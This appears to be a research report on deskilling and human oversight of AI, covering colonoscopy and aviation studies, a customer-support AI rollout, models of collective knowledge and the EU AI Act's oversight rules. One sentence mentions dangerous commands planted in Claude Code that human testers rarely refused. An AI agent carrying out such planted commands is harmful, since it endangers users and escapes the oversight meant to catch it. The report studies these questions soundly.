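A Japanese hospital had different results. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed its endoscopists from January 2021 to December 2023, with AI installed in half the examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked a running total of each group's results to see whether the endoscopists were improving or getting worse over time.

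In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. But ordinary experience over the three years could have improved their skills and hidden a loss caused by AI. The hospital also had no endoscopists who never used the system to compare them with.

Henry and East accept that detection did not decline, but they object that the Japanese endoscopists found more serious growths when AI was off. They suspect that AI draws attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so AI was unlikely to affect whether anyone saw them. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way that the matching did not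 account for.

The reply reports 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, but gives the rates as 4.6% and 3.0%. Those percentages don't fit two groups of 2,356 patients, and seem to be shares of all the growths found. Per patient, the gap in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears, though the gap in cancers, 31 against 16, remains. If Henry and East are right, AI causes errors in the examinations where it is used, which is a separate problem from lost skill.

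*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to address the question more directly. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the colon's lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

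| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. After the researchers took it away, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced group, the adjusted results are compatible with anything between a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to roughly 31%, so they do not exclude a modest loss. The results for the less experienced group are harder to interpret, because three of the seven endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and all seven had had well over a year to improve with practice.

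Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. They suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. That cannot be the full explanation, because the Japanese endoscopists also used AI throughout and their performance did not decline. The choice of measure may also matter. If the Polish endoscopists mainly missed very small adenomas, a Norwegian measure that excludes growths under 5 millimetres would not have detected the same loss.

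These studies mainly concern people who learned colonoscopy before they had AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three beginners in Kraków who trained with AI and three who trained without it, using each person's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others.

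This is some evidence against never-skilling, and the AI was the same product that the four Polish centres used. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts taught the trainees to look more thoroughly. But each group had only three trainees, so even with 6,000 patients, one or two talented people could account for the whole difference.

### Days without AI as a remedy

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, propose "deliberate AI-off practice". Hospitals would disable AI for some periods of routine work or simulation, and would track performance with and without AI as separate measures. Another letter published alongside it recommends periodic AI-free sessions for trainees.

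Van de Sande and colleagues do not think every loss of skill is harmful. If AI reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can concentrate more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. But she still needs enough unaided skill to recognise when the AI is wrong and to carry on when it is unavailable, as it could be across a whole hospital after a cyberattack.

The Polish centres already had something close to this arrangement. The AI was off for 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the second period, or 47%, far more than any likely practice schedule would require. If AI caused the fall in detection, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent the fall. The Japanese hospital had AI in only half its rooms, and unaided detection did not fall there. The amount of AI-free work therefore does not explain why the two results differed.

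What endoscopists do on those days may matter more. An endoscopist gets little feedback from an ordinary examination without AI, because she does not find out about the adenomas she missed. She could instead practise on recordings in which experts have marked every visible growth, so that she learns what she overlooked. None of the colonoscopy studies compared this kind of practice with simply turning AI off.

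AI-free days with real patients may also lead doctors to miss more adenomas. If a hospital disabled AI for one patient in ten, and AI raised detection by eight percentage points, as in the trials that Zhou cites, the hospital would find adenomas in about eight fewer people per 1,000 patients. The difference would be close to zero if AI added as little as it did at Stanford, and practising in simulation avoids this risk altogether.

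### Guidance on hand flying

On most airline flights, the autopilot moves the controls for much of the journey. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and training. It updated the alert in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. The FAA wanted airlines to write the advice into their operating policies, teach it in ground training, and reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks.

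The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) extended this advice. Flightpath management means planning and controlling an aircraft's course, speed and height, whether a person or a computer is flying it. The document therefore covers monitoring and the use of automation as well as flying by hand. Like the alerts, it recommends practices to airlines but does not require them.

The circular, AC 120-123, recommends encouraging pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and possibly an entire flight. It also recommends practising with different combinations of three systems. The autopilot moves the controls, the flight director shows the pilot which way to steer, and the autothrottle sets engine power. A pilot might turn off only the autopilot and follow the flight director, or turn off all three.

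AVweb's *FAA Wants GA Hand Flying Skills Checked* reports that the FAA also wants instructors to emphasise hand flying in private pilots' periodic reviews and instrument proficiency checks, and to make sure that pilots can use the automation and manage when it fails. Pilots already have to take these checks, so their unassisted flying would be tested whether or not they chose to practise it.

### Which flying skills fade

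Casner, Geven and colleagues showed in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) that two hand-flown approaches can exercise very different skills. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator through three phases of flight with different amounts of automation. They counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the intended speed, altitude or course.

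The pilots' handling of the aircraft had held up reasonably well, as had their instrument scan, the habit of checking the dials in a regular pattern. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of where they were without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position was "flat-out intellectual work". His team concluded that keeping these thinking skills may depend on how actively engaged pilots stay while the automation flies.

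According to a set of NASA slides, the broader lesson of the study is that people keep well-learned hand-eye skills without regular practice, but need it to stay good at recalling procedures and reasoning through problems. The working group that advised the FAA on manual flying went further, writing that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced".

The simulator study cannot show how quickly skills decline, because Casner and colleagues did not follow the same pilots over the years. Flying without a map may simply be harder, and some of the pilots may never have been good at it. Research from the 1970s provides some evidence on timing. It also found that pilots who took breaks from flying kept their handling skills, while their memory for procedures and spatial awareness declined within months. These findings may not apply to pilots who fly every week with the autopilot on.

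It is also not certain that pilots' handling skills always last. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, three of the Polish study's researchers cite a 2016 aviation paper, *Flying the needles*, as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

If Casner and colleagues are right, a pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director mostly practises the skills she is least likely to forget. She has to turn off more of the automation to practise working out the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. The lender's analyst could make a similar mistake by writing her report from an AI's list of points. She would practise writing, but not deciding which years to compare or whether to count the store leases as debt.

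### Whether practice rules work

No published study appears to show that rules on manual flying restore lost skill or reduce accidents. The case for such rules rests on experiments such as Casner and colleagues', investigations of individual accidents, and professional opinion. ICAO's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from a regional group of the United Nations aviation agency, describes a survey with 5,650 respondents. Overall, respondents said that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice and should be able to fly by hand when conditions allow. This broad agreement is a reason to take the problem seriously, but a survey cannot show how much practice is enough.

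Accident rates would be a poor test of a rule on hand flying, because serious airline accidents are so rare that even a useful rule might make no visible difference for years. The FAA also has separate guidance on recovering from stalls and other losses of control, so it would be hard to attribute a fall in accidents to hand flying.

Some accidents also have causes that hand-flying practice might not address. According to NASA's slides, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, lost awareness of its situation and did not make sense of it in time. The slides list this problem separately from atrophied skills. Bainbridge's argument that people monitor poorly when little happens would apply even to a pilot who flies well by hand.

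A better test would randomly assign some pilots to extra practice and assess every pilot in the study in a simulator, with the automation off, before the practice starts and a year later. The same design would work for endoscopists, who are easier to study in one respect because each does hundreds of examinations a year, all with recorded results.

### What hospitals have adopted

In hospitals, most measures against deskilling are still proposals. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". In *Reply to Lei et al*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026) explain that the European endoscopy society's guidance on AI training only raises awareness of the risks, because the evidence does not support anything more specific. They consider simulation a promising way to protect life-critical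 skills such as resuscitation. They also compare AI to the calculator, which made people worse at arithmetic but was worth having.

Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that the hospital group Banner Health has a formal scheme for scrutinising every AI tool before it reaches trainees, because its head of academic delivery fears that AI is quietly eroding clinical skills. The scheme may keep a harmful tool away from beginners, but it gives experienced doctors no practice without the tools they already use. No hospital or company seems to have published results from an aviation-style scheme of scheduled work without AI.

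### Measuring unaided performance

Van de Sande and colleagues propose keeping separate records of work with and without AI, which would at least show whether there is a problem. Many endoscopy units could begin with data they already collect. Norway's national registry, which Pedersen and colleagues used, records how often each endoscopist finds a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Stanford's unit reports each endoscopist's detection rate and inspection time, and helps those with low rates improve.

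Checking individuals this way is harder than it looks. If someone's true detection rate is *p*, and a hospital compares two periods with *n* examinations in each, the 95% margin of error for the change is approximately:

**1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)**

With a detection rate of 25% and 100 examinations in each period, the margin of error on the change between periods is 12 percentage points, so a fall the size of the one in Poland would be indistinguishable from chance variation. To have a good chance of detecting that fall in one endoscopist, the hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations per period. The Polish endoscopists averaged around 40, which is why Budzyń and colleagues advise caution about their individual results.

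A hospital could combine the results of all its endoscopists, which would show a general decline but not who needed help. Or it could test each person on the same set of recorded examinations every year, as a screening programme could with old mammograms. Everyone would face the same growths, so the hospital would need fewer cases to compare them. A recording cannot test how well someone moves the camera to see behind a fold in the bowel, so the hospital would still need some results from real examinations.

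The lender could do something similar with old company accounts. Once or twice a year, each analyst would assess several retailers without AI, and a senior colleague would compare the reports with what later happened to the companies. A retailer can fail through bad luck, so the colleague should also check whether the analyst noticed the leases and questioned the one-off fall in profit. An analyst who misses them could then practise that part of the work instead of writing whole reports without AI.

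## What a company keeps: the customer-support rollout

Testing staff on old cases takes planning, but a software failure can create a similar test by accident, because people who normally have AI must work without it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) analyses a rollout in which this happened occasionally. The study covers 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American software company.

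### The rollout

The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what was wrong. From autumn 2020 the company gave some workers an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which suggested replies and linked to internal technical documents. They could send, edit or ignore each suggestion. The assistant's developer had trained it on past chats, labelled by outcome and by whether they came from the company's best performers.

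Training places and money were limited, so workers got access at different times, and 1,636 had it by the end. This let the researchers compare the change in each worker's results with the change over the same months among colleagues without the assistant. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison group. Before getting access, the support workers resolved an average of 1.97 problems an hour. The assistant raised this by 0.30, or 15%, with no clear change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems solved.

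Managers chose which workers got access first, and they may have picked people who were about to improve anyway. But the estimated gain was larger when the researchers used the date a worker's team first got access, which depended less on the individual.

Results varied widely around the average. The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, compared with eight to ten months for those who never had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve, because the newcomers may only have been following the assistant's suggestions.

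### Why the outages are evidence of learning

The assistant makes no suggestions during an outage, so if a worker is still faster than before she had it, something else must explain the extra speed. Learning is an obvious candidate. The outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and workers had no reason to prepare for them. In one case, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle.

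When the assistant was working, people with access finished chats about 10 to 15% faster than before. They were also faster during outages. That gain was small after one month of using the assistant and clear after three.

Experience alone probably doesn't explain this, because it should have helped everyone. During outages, workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month were much faster, while those who had followed few were no faster, even after long access. But workers chose how many suggestions to follow, so those who followed more may already have been keener to learn.

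The outage estimates are also rough. The estimated gain of 15 to 25% is larger than the gain when the assistant was working, which suggests that the chats during outages were different or easier. Some workers kept their suggestions while colleagues lost theirs. The researchers could measure only how long these chats took, so they do not know whether customers' problems were solved as often. The comparison is with workers' own speed before they had the assistant, so it is weak evidence about people who had it from their first day and may never have learned to work without it.

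### Why an editable suggestion can teach

Suppose a customer can't log in. A new support worker plans to reset the password, but the assistant suggests first asking whether the customer recently changed email addresses. The worker compares this with her own plan, sends the question and gets a reply within a minute or so. If the address was the cause, she has learned a better first question, which she can probably use again that week. If the assistant had handled the whole chat, she would have seen neither the question nor the reply.

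Brynjolfsson and colleagues think workers learned by trying suggestions and watching how customers responded. The company's coaching gave them much less to learn from. Managers met each worker once a week, could review only a few chats, and often just pointed out a poor statistic, such as long chat times.

The support workers who followed the most suggestions learned the most, whereas the developers who pasted in an assistant's code learned little. One reason is that a customer's answer shows whether a question was a good one, while working code gives no sign of why it works. The support workers also did much of the work themselves. Even the third who followed suggestions most often used only about half of them, and the assistant made no suggestion in 30 to 40% of chats, so everyone had regular practice without it.

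### From the worker to the company

Industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year, so the company soon loses most of what workers learn from the assistant, although fewer workers, especially new ones, left once they had it. The company keeps only what it has recorded. The assistant is a new kind of record because it turns the habits of the best workers, which many of them could not have written down, into suggestions for everyone else.

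The chats show some of this transfer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar low-skilled workers' chats were in meaning to those of high-skilled workers, with 1 for identical. Among workers with the assistant, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.61, mostly because the less skilled changed how they wrote. Changes in what customers asked about could account for part of the rise.

Whether such a record is part of the company's institutional learning depends on what the company can do with it. Riva and colleagues propose asking how far an organisation can access, control, verify and transfer the knowledge it relies on. An outside firm built this assistant, so if the support company changed supplier, it would keep the old chats but might lose the ability to turn them into advice.

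The assistant also needs good new chats to learn from. The best workers followed its suggestions more and more, although the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions will have less original work to learn from, and they ask whether firms should pay top workers for the examples they provide. They found no sign that the assistant had become worse during the study.

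*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss among the best workers in a randomised trial at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba. The trial tested an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each customer-support chat. Weaker workers gained most, but customers of the top fifth of workers gave lower ratings and came back more often with the same problem. Overreliance is an unlikely cause, because these workers used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it. They spent longer away from each chat, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. The trial did not test long-term learning.

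### March's model of a shared code

Nobody has followed a company long enough to see whether it loses knowledge when its employees all take the same advice. The reasons to expect this come from theoretical models, the oldest of which predates generative AI by decades.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploitation, which is making better use of what an organisation already knows, from exploration, which is trying things whose value is uncertain. In March's model, reality is a list of facts, each with one of two values. Each member of the organisation has beliefs about some of these facts, and those beliefs may be wrong. The organisation also has a "code", which is its shared beliefs, such as those in its manuals and rules.

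In every round, members adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, and the code moves towards the majority view among members who are currently right about more facts than it is. Neither the members nor the code has direct access to the facts.

If members adopt the code quickly, they soon all agree with it. From then on nobody knows anything that could correct it, so its remaining mistakes become permanent. If they adopt it slowly, the organisation usually ends up knowing more. Milosevic (2015) explains in *Exploration and Exploitation*, a set of notes on the paper, that slow learners stay different long enough for the organisation to learn from them and improve the code.

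A small calculation shows how much the speed matters. Suppose a support worker is right about something that the code has wrong, and adopts the code's view with probability *p* in each round. The chance that she still holds her own view after *n* rounds is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

She has a 35% chance of still being right after ten rounds if *p* is 10%, but only a 0.1% chance if *p* is 50%. At 50%, the company has almost certainly lost the correction unless it entered the code early.

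March also found that some staff turnover helps when members adopt the code quickly. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but their beliefs differ from the code in ways that can improve it. When members adopt the code slowly, turnover only reduces knowledge.

The benefits and costs fall on different people. Milosevic notes that the gains in knowledge come disproportionately from slow learners and go disproportionately to fast ones. A support worker who tries her own method instead of the AI's suggestion may help the company, but she risks a slower chat, and the software company paid bonuses for chats per hour.

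An AI assistant probably makes people adopt the shared code faster. It may also make the code learn faster, since the company records every chat and how it ended. March's model does not settle which effect is larger. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, reports a related result for an AI that pools people's beliefs and feeds them back. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different environments. The paper also finds that replacing several specialised systems with one general system makes learning worse in at least one area.

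Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, apply this line of thought to companies that let software make decisions. People develop different ways of doing a job because they deal directly with its surroundings and reason about causes. If one algorithm makes the decisions throughout a company, the company may have fewer routines to compare, and its staff may know less about why a routine works.

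A lender could replace its analysts' judgements with a program that accurately predicts which retailers will default. As long as conditions stay the same, the lender makes fewer bad loans. When shoppers move online and the old patterns break, the lender has no analysts using a different method and few who understood why the patterns held. This argument from Balasubramanian and colleagues is theoretical, and they did not measure the effect in real firms.

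### How accurate advice could erode shared knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a whole community and make the motive for learning explicit. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how retailers' debts work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this retailer's leases. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both are close enough to the truth:

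**P(success) = G(X) × G(Y)**

*X* is the precision of the community's general knowledge, *Y* is the precision of a person's knowledge of her case, and *G* turns precision into the chance of being close enough.

The model has three more assumptions. Effort spent on a case also adds a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer who fixes a rare bug posts the solution online. The person gains almost nothing from that contribution, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. The AI gives advice only about the particular case.

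Good advice reduces the reward for effort. At a precision of 1, the chance of judging the case correctly is 68%. If the AI raises precision to 4, the chance is 95%, and a little extra effort by the person improves it only about a ninth as much, so it makes sense for her to work less. Her own decisions do not suffer, but the community loses what that effort would have contributed.

General knowledge also goes out of date, so it needs constant renewal:

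**1 / next period's X = 1 / (X + new contributions) + drift**

For example, if *X* is 4 and drift is 0.05, new contributions of 1 keep *X* at exactly 4. If contributions fell to 0.5 and stayed there, *X* would sink to about 2.9. But as *X* fell, people would put in still less effort, because case knowledge is worth less to people with less general understanding, and *X* would fall further.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can eventually fall to zero only if effort responds very strongly to rewards, with an elasticity above 4. At exactly 4, halving the reward for learning would cut effort to a sixteenth. They note that professions with compulsory training are less exposed. With weaker responses, general knowledge still falls as AI becomes more accurate, but it settles at a positive level. In both cases, people's long-run welfare peaks at an intermediate level of accuracy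 and falls beyond it.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's cohorts are identical and do not overlap. In most workplaces, experienced people work beside newcomers and can teach them. The assumption that AI advises only on particular cases also looks doubtful, since people routinely ask chatbots to explain general principles. When Acemoglu and colleagues extended the model to AI that improves knowledge sharing or produces new knowledge, the erosion remained unless those effects were strong.

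*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), Stone Center's summary of the paper, describes the drastic policy that follows from the model, a temporary ban on AI agents and then a permanent cap on their accuracy. Few companies would choose less accurate advice for their own staff. They can more easily use another of the model's results, that better pooling of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. The model assumes that the lender's analyst ignores her contribution to shared knowledge, but she has a reason to make it if she gets credit for adding the leases to a shared checklist.

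The Stone Center summary cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, as suggestive evidence. People do seem to be asking AI instead, but fewer posts may mean less new shared knowledge or just fewer repeats of easy questions.

### Where to spend scarce review

Companies can also build knowledge through the checking they already do, for example when code reviewers explain their comments. Heydari simulated a company that can do very little checking. Four cases arrive in each of 30 periods. AI handles every case in three stages, each in a different specialty, and a case succeeds only if all three are right. At first, the AI gets each stage wrong 40% of the time, so only 0.6³, or 21.6%, of unreviewed cases succeed.

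In each period, a specialist can review one stage of one case. If that stage contains an error, she at first corrects it 40% of the time. Each review has a 25% chance of raising that rate, first to 65% and then to 90%. Each correction has an 80% chance of lowering the AI's error rate at that stage, first to 25% and then to 10%. The table shows the expected number of successful cases for different ways of allocating reviews, after a deduction for reviewing and with later cases counted slightly less.

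| How the company allocates reviews | Successful cases, net |
|---|---|
| At random | 26.30 |
| In strict rotation | 26.60 |
| By the best schedule fixed in advance | 26.62 |
| By responding to how people and AI have improved | 29.15 |

A simple rule does almost exactly as well as the best responsive policy. The company reviews the stage whose AI is least accurate, breaking ties in favour of the stage with the more capable specialist, and stops when every AI has reached its highest accuracy. The last period requires a special calculation.

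The rule suits the simulation, where nobody forgets anything and the company always knows how good each person and each AI is. In a real firm, breaking ties in favour of the stronger specialist would give weaker ones less practice. Stopping reviews would also be risky, because specialists' skills could fade while 10% of the AI's work at each stage was still wrong. The simulation gives good reason to move reviewers as conditions change, but it cannot show how much review a company needs to keep its people competent.

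When Heydari switched off the AI's ability to improve, responding to progress had almost no advantage over the best fixed schedule. When he switched off the specialists' learning instead, the advantage fell from 2.53 cases to 1.04. In this company, human expertise is valuable largely because it produces corrections that improve the AI.

### Evidence that AI makes work more alike

There is more direct evidence for the loss of variety that worried March, though most of it was not gathered inside companies. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which 293 people wrote short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Evaluators rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

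In another experiment, Jo and Raghavan rewarded some writers for originality. These writers copied fewer of the AI's suggestions word for word, and their texts varied more, although still less than texts written without AI. An employer can therefore recover some of the variety by rewarding originality.

A study of 41.3 million scientific papers found a similar pattern. Scientists who adopted AI tools published more and received more citations, but research using AI concentrated on topics with plenty of data. The study is observational and covers several generations of AI, so it does not isolate the effect of chatbots.

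Heydari points out that people who never talk to each other can still end up with similar ideas if they consult the same AI. A company therefore cannot count on separate teams to produce different ideas. But similar work is not always a bad sign. People may agree because the evidence supports one answer, and the support workers' chats became more alike partly because weaker workers wrote more like good ones. Similarity becomes harmful when the shared answer is wrong or conditions change, and nobody has tried anything else.

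### A healthcare system and other organisations

Few researchers have watched an organisation's knowledge change as it adopts generative AI. The closest example is Wiesenfeld and Kellogg's long-term case study of one healthcare system. According to Riva and colleagues, the study shows that generative AI can expand the ways an organisation searches for, creates, passes on and forgets knowledge, but only if the organisation has suitable structures, processes and skills. Forgetting can be useful. Amazon's outdated wiki page, for example, did harm because nobody had removed it.

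The study is based on extended fieldwork in a single organisation, with no comparison that could show the effects of AI. It is good evidence that buying the tool is not enough, but only weak evidence of how much any particular arrangement adds.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) illustrates such arrangements with cases from predictive maintenance, where AI estimates when a machine is likely to need repair. Specialists interpret the AI's output together, adapt how they work and refine the rules for improving the system. If one technician discovers that a certain warning is usually false, everyone can then change what they do. If each technician consulted the AI alone, several might discover this without passing it on.

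### Measuring what the organisation retains

Riva and colleagues suggest that organisations track how varied solutions are and how well teams cope with outages, as well as knowledge transfer and staff turnover. They predict that teams will do worse in outages if they have relied on a shared AI instead of practising or documenting what it encodes. Nobody has yet tested this prediction. A support company could collect the evidence as follows.

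| Measure | How to collect it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during outages | Turn the AI off for randomly chosen staff for a few hours, and record speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction | Staff may put off hard cases until it returns |
| Continuity after turnover | When an experienced person leaves, follow how colleagues handle the problems she used to take, with and without AI | The AI may hide the gap until it fails |
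| Transfer between teams | Record how long a new fix takes to reach other teams, and ask them to explain it | People may copy a fix they do not understand |
| Variety of solutions | Give several people the same unusual problem and compare their approaches | They may agree because one answer is clearly best |
| Corrections to shared knowledge | Count how often staff correct the manual or the AI's advice, and check whether the corrections were right | A low count may mean either good advice or nobody checking |

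Planned outages would fix the main weakness in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' evidence. If a company chose the staff and hours at random, the chats would be no easier than usual, and the company could also check whether customers' problems had been solved. Because the least skilled workers would lose the most help during these outages, a company might begin with an hour a month.

Turnover is harder to study because companies cannot assign resignations at random, but they can study ordinary absences instead. When the lender's expert on retailers goes on holiday for three weeks, her colleagues have to assess the retail chains using whatever she has written down. If they overlook the store leases, she can add them to the checklist when she returns, which she could not do if she had resigned.

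The company should take all these measurements before it introduces AI, or at least before it extends AI to another team. The support study could detect learning during outages only because the company had already recorded how long each worker's chats took without the assistant.

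## Oversight required by law: the EU AI Act

Most organisations can decide whether to take such measurements and how staff should check an AI's work, but the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or identify faces at a distance, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lender's analyst falls outside these rules because she assesses companies, but they would cover a colleague who uses an AI score to decide on personal loans.

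### What overseers must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as amended in July 2026, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

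As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the risk of overreliance, or automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

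A loan officer would therefore need to know, for example, that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, and would need the power to lend to someone the system had rejected.

Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could mean that no second person checks the match in some of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

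The word "separately" matters because two people who see the same high-confidence match may make the same mistake, as two readers of a mammogram can. Article 14 does not specify whether the second person may know the first person's answer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system used for one of the listed high-risk purposes helps to make decisions about them. Otherwise, deployers may organise oversight as they like. Police who use AI to identify people in recorded footage also may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the AI's output.

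### When the duties apply

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Their stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
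|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and personal credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were on the market before these dates | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems that were on the market before these dates | Only after a significant change in design |

The exemption in the last row could matter for years. If a provider sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. But AI software changes often, so many systems may lose the exemption quickly.

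The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an edition of the new regulation, lists no amendment that rewrites Article 14 or Article 26. However, the Commission can now limit certain requirements, including Article 14, for AI in regulated products where product law already gives at least as much protection. It has until August 2027 to specify where these limits apply.

### Whether a person reduces the errors

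Article 14 assumes that a capable person with the right tools will make a high-risk system safer. The broadest test of that assumption comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. To compare such different tasks, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations:

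**g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores**

| People with AI, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly from tasks where people chose between set options, as a loan officer does. In tasks that involved creating something, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

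If the law requires an overseer, the alternative is usually to let the AI decide alone, so the useful comparison is between the AI with a person and the AI alone. Neither average quite makes that comparison, but Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that does, for two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Adding a person to the AI raised errors from 27 to 31 in every 100 hotel reviews, but cut them from 27 to 10 in every 100 photographs.

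The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight reduces errors where the overseer is better than the system and may add errors where she is worse. The Act does not require a deployer to find out whether its own staff are better or worse than the system.

The experiments only partly resemble legal oversight. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision in every case, whereas an overseer might step in only when something looks wrong. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, so an overseer who prevents one disaster but adds four trivial mistakes would lower the score despite having done her job. But people may not catch the disasters, since testers refused few of the dangerous commands planted in Claude Code.

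The problem persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

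Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a better role for the loan officer than reassessing the same figures as the system. She could check whether the applicant's documents are genuine or ask about a gap in employment, and leave the arithmetic to the software.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Governments relied on human oversight well before the AI Act. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. It found that the policies assume, without testing, that people can do this. The evidence it reviewed suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect.

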